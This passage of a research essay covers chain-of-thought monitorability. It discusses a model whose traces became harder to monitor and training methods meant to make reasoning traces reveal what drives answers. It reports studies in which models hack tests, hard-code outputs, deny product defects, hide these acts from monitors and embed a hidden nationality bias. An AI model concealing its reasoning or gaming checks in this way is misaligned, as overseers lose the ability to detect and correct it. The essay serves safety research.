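Astra, released in September, has far more control over its traces than its predecessors. Longer traces are harder to control, and Astra's are shorter, so the system card compares traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In its own test, UK AISI found 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

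In one example from the system card, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace debating whether to obey and then failed to. Astra alternated from the first word. In another example, the instruction was not to reason about the question at all. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. This requires control over the trace, but also the ability to find the answer without writing out its reasoning, and Astra has much more of both than GPT-5.5.

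These tests measure how well a model follows instructions, and a model that can write in alternating capitals on request may never choose to leave anything out. But the March results had given some reason to think that even a model with a motive to leave things out could not do so reliably, and that reason is now much weaker.

### Competing explanations

OpenAI does not think that direct pressure caused the drop in Astra's monitorability. Tomek Korbak, then at the company and the first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, attributed the drop to "a jump in intelligence" and ruled out both direct pressure on the trace and changes in architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Korbak's remarks, which also include an early diagnosis of the rise in controllability. Controllability had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models, and was strongly correlated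 with no-trace capability across a few generations.

The November findings of Wang, Pachocki and colleagues point to both reinforcement learning and text written by other models. A model that imitates text from a more controllable one may pick up the same control. The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to explain, because it is the reverse of what OpenAI had seen in OLMo-3. One possible reason is that OLMo-3 was trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewards following detailed instructions about wording. A frontier model trains on many tasks that do reward this in the output, and the skill may carry over to the trace through shared weights, as a habit of omission does. No published experiment has tested this explanation.

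*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The decline was larger than earlier trends suggested, and as far as the post's author knows, nobody predicted it. One possible cause is Astra's use of recurrent depth, which Fortune (2026) reported had alarmed safety experts, although OpenAI maintains that its effect in Astra is small. Another is accidental exposure of traces to graders, which had happened with several earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was not affected, and no one has produced evidence that Astra was.

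The post's most interesting observation is that monitorability fell mostly in tests where someone could hold the reasoning against the model, such as those involving destructive actions or health questions. In some other tests, it stayed almost perfect. If models had become better at silent reasoning in general, we would expect monitorability to have fallen just as much on harmless subjects. It might not have if the tests where it fell also happened to need less written reasoning, which the post acknowledges is possible.

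Indirect pressure would produce much the same pattern. Developers train outputs most strictly on dangerous and sensitive subjects, so any spillover should make traces more guarded on those subjects first. OpenAI's own account is consistent with this. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three causes for the decline in monitorability. Models have become better at reasoning without words, they are increasingly able to manipulate their own reasoning, and they now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, "thus blurring the boundary we aim to preserve".

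The argument from motive depends on a boundary between trace and output. When R1-Zero solved an equation, a marker showed where the trace ended and the answer began. But an agent that works for hours may write hundreds of messages between stretches of private reasoning, and training on each message can affect the reasoning around it.

A developer's options depend on which explanation is right. It can find and fix an accident with graders, decide against recurrent depth, or try reward targeting. But if the cause is capability alone, as OpenAI mostly believes, keeping graders away from the trace will not stop the decline. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* calls this the worst case and argues that everyone, including OpenAI, should hope this explanation is wrong.

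## Rewarding traces for being informative

Keeping graders away from the trace removes an incentive for the model to hide its reasoning, but doesn't give it a reason to be open. Several groups have tried to encourage openness, either by changing the traces a model writes before reinforcement learning starts or by changing what the training reinforces. Most of these methods put direct pressure on the trace, which OpenAI's researchers had advised against, but they do so to make it more open.

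### Starting from better traces

If selection can only spread what a model already writes occasionally, a developer can first teach the model to write informative traces. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight puzzles where causal importance (how much the answer depends on the trace) and sufficiency (whether the trace makes sense without the question) had both ended near zero. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to solve examples as if it were teaching a student, and trained their small model to imitate the traces. They did not train it on the final answers, so that it would learn a way of reasoning rather than the solutions. Then they trained it with outcome reward as before.

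| Traces imitated | Causal importance after outcome reward | Sufficiency after outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Both measures kept rising during the reinforcement learning, although the reward did not depend on the trace. In the grid puzzle, the model began writing out the intermediate grids it had previously omitted.

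Neither measure shows whether a trace mentions a hidden cause of the answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly to mention such causes in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B exam questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and collected the cases where the model switched to the cued answer without admitting why. For each case, Claude 4 Sonnet lightly edited the trace the model had written for the same question without the cue, so that it followed the cue and admitted doing so. They then trained the model to imitate the edited traces. Where a cue had not changed the answer, they trained the model on its own ordinary trace, which contained no admission.

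This preparation used two kinds of cue. Reinforcement learning then used seven, and rewarded the model for choosing the cued wrong answer. The main measure was the share of all responses that followed a cue silently:

undisclosed hacks = share that follow the cue × (1 − verbalisation rate)

For comparison, the researchers trained one model with no preparation and another that they had first taught to ignore cues. These are the results for the five cues that the preparation had left out:

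| Preparation | Verbalisation before reinforcement learning | Verbalisation after | Undisclosed hacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Taught to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Taught to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time. One model had been taught to ignore cues, but the reward reversed this, and the model was then even less open than the one with no preparation.

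The rise from 43% to 94% is some of the best evidence for the argument from selection, because the reward did not depend on the trace. The high starting rate probably explains only part of the rise. In the edited examples, every trace that admitted a cue's influence went on to follow the cue, so admissions occurred together with the rewarded answer. A model that mentions a cue to reject it loses the reward, which may be why Anthropic's quiz model showed the opposite result.

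The admissions also became less useful as training went on. Early ones often named the answer that the model would otherwise have given, while later ones were more like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." Turpin and colleagues checked how well admissions distinguished responses that a cue had influenced from those it had not. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the model started at 68%, peaked at 77% and fell to 57% as it came to admit influence almost every time. By then cues were influencing almost every response, so most of the admissions were true, even though the model was making them almost automatically.

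The researchers raise two further doubts. The new cues resembled the ones in the preparation, and a model might still not describe a hack that it would ordinarily be very unlikely to mention. Also, on tasks that need written reasoning, teaching a model to discuss hacks might lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

### Making the answer depend on the trace

Yu and colleagues also tried adding their measures to the reward, with no example traces:

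R = outcome reward + α × SR, or R = outcome reward + β × CIR

Rewarding either causal importance or sufficiency generally raised the other as well. With both weights at 1, final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome reward alone, though it rose more slowly at first. Three further runs with the causal importance reward, at a weight of 0.8, gave similar accuracy. The sufficiency experiment was not repeated because of the cost of calling the outside model that judges sufficiency.

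A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers measured sufficiency again after deleting any paraphrase of the question. It had still improved. But a trace can score well on these measures and still be nonsense. In one puzzle, the model has to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model trained for causal importance wrote two lists of three-digit numbers with no visible connection to the string, then gave 557 as the answer. A model trained for sufficiency counted ten swaps for either arrangement, then gave −1 as the minimum.

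Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, changed how training updates the model's weights so that it would do less to strengthen direct connections from the prompt to the answer. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight update. Another method stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the algorithm computes the update. They left the reward unchanged, and neither method scores what the trace contains.

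They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model that had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing visible tests. The model learned to hard-code a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, its trace almost never showed this table. Three of the four methods they tried made the table appear far more often, but the model still cheated, and it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests whichever method they used.

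Jia and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. Over ordinary training, the model became less and less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady, and about 90% of the traces that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly. The 90% figure may be too high. In the group's arithmetic test, a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, and a trace that argues for that number will usually contain it anyway.

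### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is how much the trace z reduces uncertainty about the output y, for someone who already has the prompt x:

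I(y; z | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty. Suppose a model hard-codes the answers to a coding problem in half of its responses and solves it honestly in the other half. Before reading a trace, we have one bit of uncertainty about which kind of program will follow. Reading the trace removes the whole bit if every trace makes the kind of program clear, and none of it if every trace sounds like honest work.

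To turn this into a reward for one response, the algorithm compares the probability of the output after its own trace with its average probability after all n traces sampled for the same prompt:

rᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) × [log π(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ π(yᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here |yᵢ| is the length of the output. The model being trained computes all the probabilities, so no second model has to process the trace. Suppose the hard-coded program has a probability of 0.9 after four of the eight traces, which plan it, and 0.1 after the other four. A response that plans and then writes the program earns log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, before dividing by length. If the program is equally likely after all eight traces, the reward is zero.

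The researchers first tested the reward where models could cheat. In one set of hard mathematics problems, the checking program accepted any negative number, and the prompt hinted at this. Rewarded only for passing, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write genuine-looking working and then give a negative answer. A monitor reading the traces became much less accurate. This is further evidence against the argument from motive, because nothing in the reward penalised openness.

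Penalizing the model whenever the monitor suspected a hack made the traces even more misleading. When the researchers kept the penalty and added the mutual-information reward, the monitor stayed accurate and the model never started using the hack. The benefit was smaller in a task that involved translating mathematics into the proof language Lean, where the model still cheated, but less often.

### Repairing damaged traces

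*Monitorability Is Trainable* makes mutual information the goal of a separate training stage, with no task reward. The researchers' two main changes were to concentrate the reward on the least informative three-quarters of traces and to limit how far the model could change which outputs follow a given trace. The limit is there to discourage private codes. If "let me be careful" came to mean "hard-code the answers", traces would predict outputs better, but the same words would lead to a different program than before, which the limit penalizes.

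They applied this stage to a coding model that had learned to conceal its hacks under a monitor's penalty, and to a customer-support model that denied product defects. The support model had learned concealment from invented documents, some of which described a threat of shutdown and a monitor that read its reasoning. The last row is the product of the rates above it, which is approximately the share of responses in which the model misbehaved and the monitor missed it.

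| | Coding model: before | After | Support model: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the tests, or denies a defect | 86% | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| Share of these that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Misbehaves without being caught | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

Longer traces do not explain the coding result. When the researchers rewarded length alone until the traces were about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the hacks.

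Much of the gain came from the model behaving better rather than from its traces becoming more candid. The researchers distinguish revelation, in which a model keeps its strategy and exposes it, from replacement, in which it changes both its strategy and its trace. The coding model's share of correct programs rose from 11% to 49%, and when the researchers gave its new traces to the old model, the old model wrote correct code about as often as the retrained one. The improvement therefore came mainly from traces that already led to honest solutions. That is welcome, but it is not evidence that the model had learned to admit what it was doing. The monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining hacks.

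A length penalty had caused a third model to leave detail out of its traces. The new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. The 56% figure depends on another model's ratings of how complete and readable the traces were, and such ratings can be misleading. When Anwar and colleagues added the monitor's penalty in their mathematics task, the completeness rating rose from 2.1 to 3.3 out of 4, even though the traces had become less useful as evidence of cheating.

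The results for undamaged models are more modest. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful requests and had monitors predict from part of its trace whether the answer would be safe. On three benchmarks, the stronger monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75%, from 68% to 73% and from 65% to 70%. After training, the traces less often described a plan to comply that the answer didn't carry out, but they influenced the answer no more than before. In a separate test on ethical dilemmas, the share of traces with at least one passage that affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, a change well within the margin of error.

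### Whether to train on traces at all

Baker and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers not apply strong optimisation to the traces of frontier models. In their experiment, a penalty taught an agent to stop mentioning its hacks in its traces while it went on hacking. The worry extends beyond that experiment because a grader can score only the text it is given, so training favours text that satisfies the grader, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. The researchers hoped that later work would find a way round this.

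*Monitorability Is Trainable* replies that the new objective uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model gets no information that would help it evade a particular one. The objective also does not penalize the model for admitting a hack, and an announced hack scores higher than a silent one if the announcement makes the hack easier to predict.

This seems right about evasion, but it doesn't cover all the methods. The sufficiency reward uses GPT-4o-mini as a reader, so a model could learn that reader's quirks. Like OpenAI, Turpin and colleagues suggest using a model's admissions of hacking to find and repair flaws in the reward, or to discard bad answers, but not training against the admissions.

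An objective that does not train models to evade monitors might still reward traces that explain nothing. Anwar and colleagues proved that a trace must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that this is not sufficient. A copy of the answer can carry such information, as can an explanation made up after the fact. To see whether models would exploit this, they told GPT-OSS-120B in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, although a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1%. Copying earns little extra reward when the other traces for the same question lead to the same answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deleting the copies hardly changed how well the traces worked for monitoring.

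### How the loan model's traces would score

Traces that predict the answer but omit its cause, like the loan model's, are a harder test. Suppose that early in training the model approves a Canadian applicant in four of eight responses. After a trace in which it calls his deficit minor, it approves with probability 0.95, and after one in which it finds financial strain, 0.05. If it approves after the first trace, the reward is log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits out of a possible 1. A trace reading "Canadian, therefore approve" would get the same reward if it also raised the probability of approval to 0.95.

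Once the model has learned the rule, it approves this applicant whatever it writes, so the reward is close to zero for every trace, honest or not. The reward measures what a trace adds for someone who has the prompt and knows how the model responds to it. A human reader has the prompt but doesn't know the rule. The same problem would affect Anthropic's quiz model, which followed the hint on more than 99% of prompts. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when the aim is to monitor how a model computes its output rather than a property of the output itself.

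The safeguard against private codes would not help either. A commenter on *Do models say what they learn?* guessed that the model's decision might depend on little more than a count of words such as "precarious" and "deficit". If so, those words work as a code for nationality, but they also led to rejection before training. The model now uses them in different cases, which the safeguard permits.

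Other objectives have a similar weakness. Jia and colleagues require that a trace determine the answer, that the answer depend on the trace, and that the prompt add little once the trace is known. The loan traces roughly meet all three conditions, since about 85% of recommendations stayed the same when the nationality in the prompt changed. Making the decision depend more on the trace might only make the financial excuses more reliable.

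Training on admissions comes closest to what the loan case needs, because the edited examples name the cause. But someone has to know some causes in advance to write the examples, and nobody has tested whether a model trained to admit that it used a professor's hint would also admit a preference for Canadians.

In a more general test, a reader would use the Canadian's trace to predict the model's decision on an American with identical finances. The reader would wrongly predict approval. Jia and colleagues cite a method called counterfactual simulation training, which rewards traces that help a second model make such predictions correctly. This method would rightly penalize the loan traces for leading readers to wrong predictions. But it would also put a reader back into training, and the model might learn to satisfy that reader.
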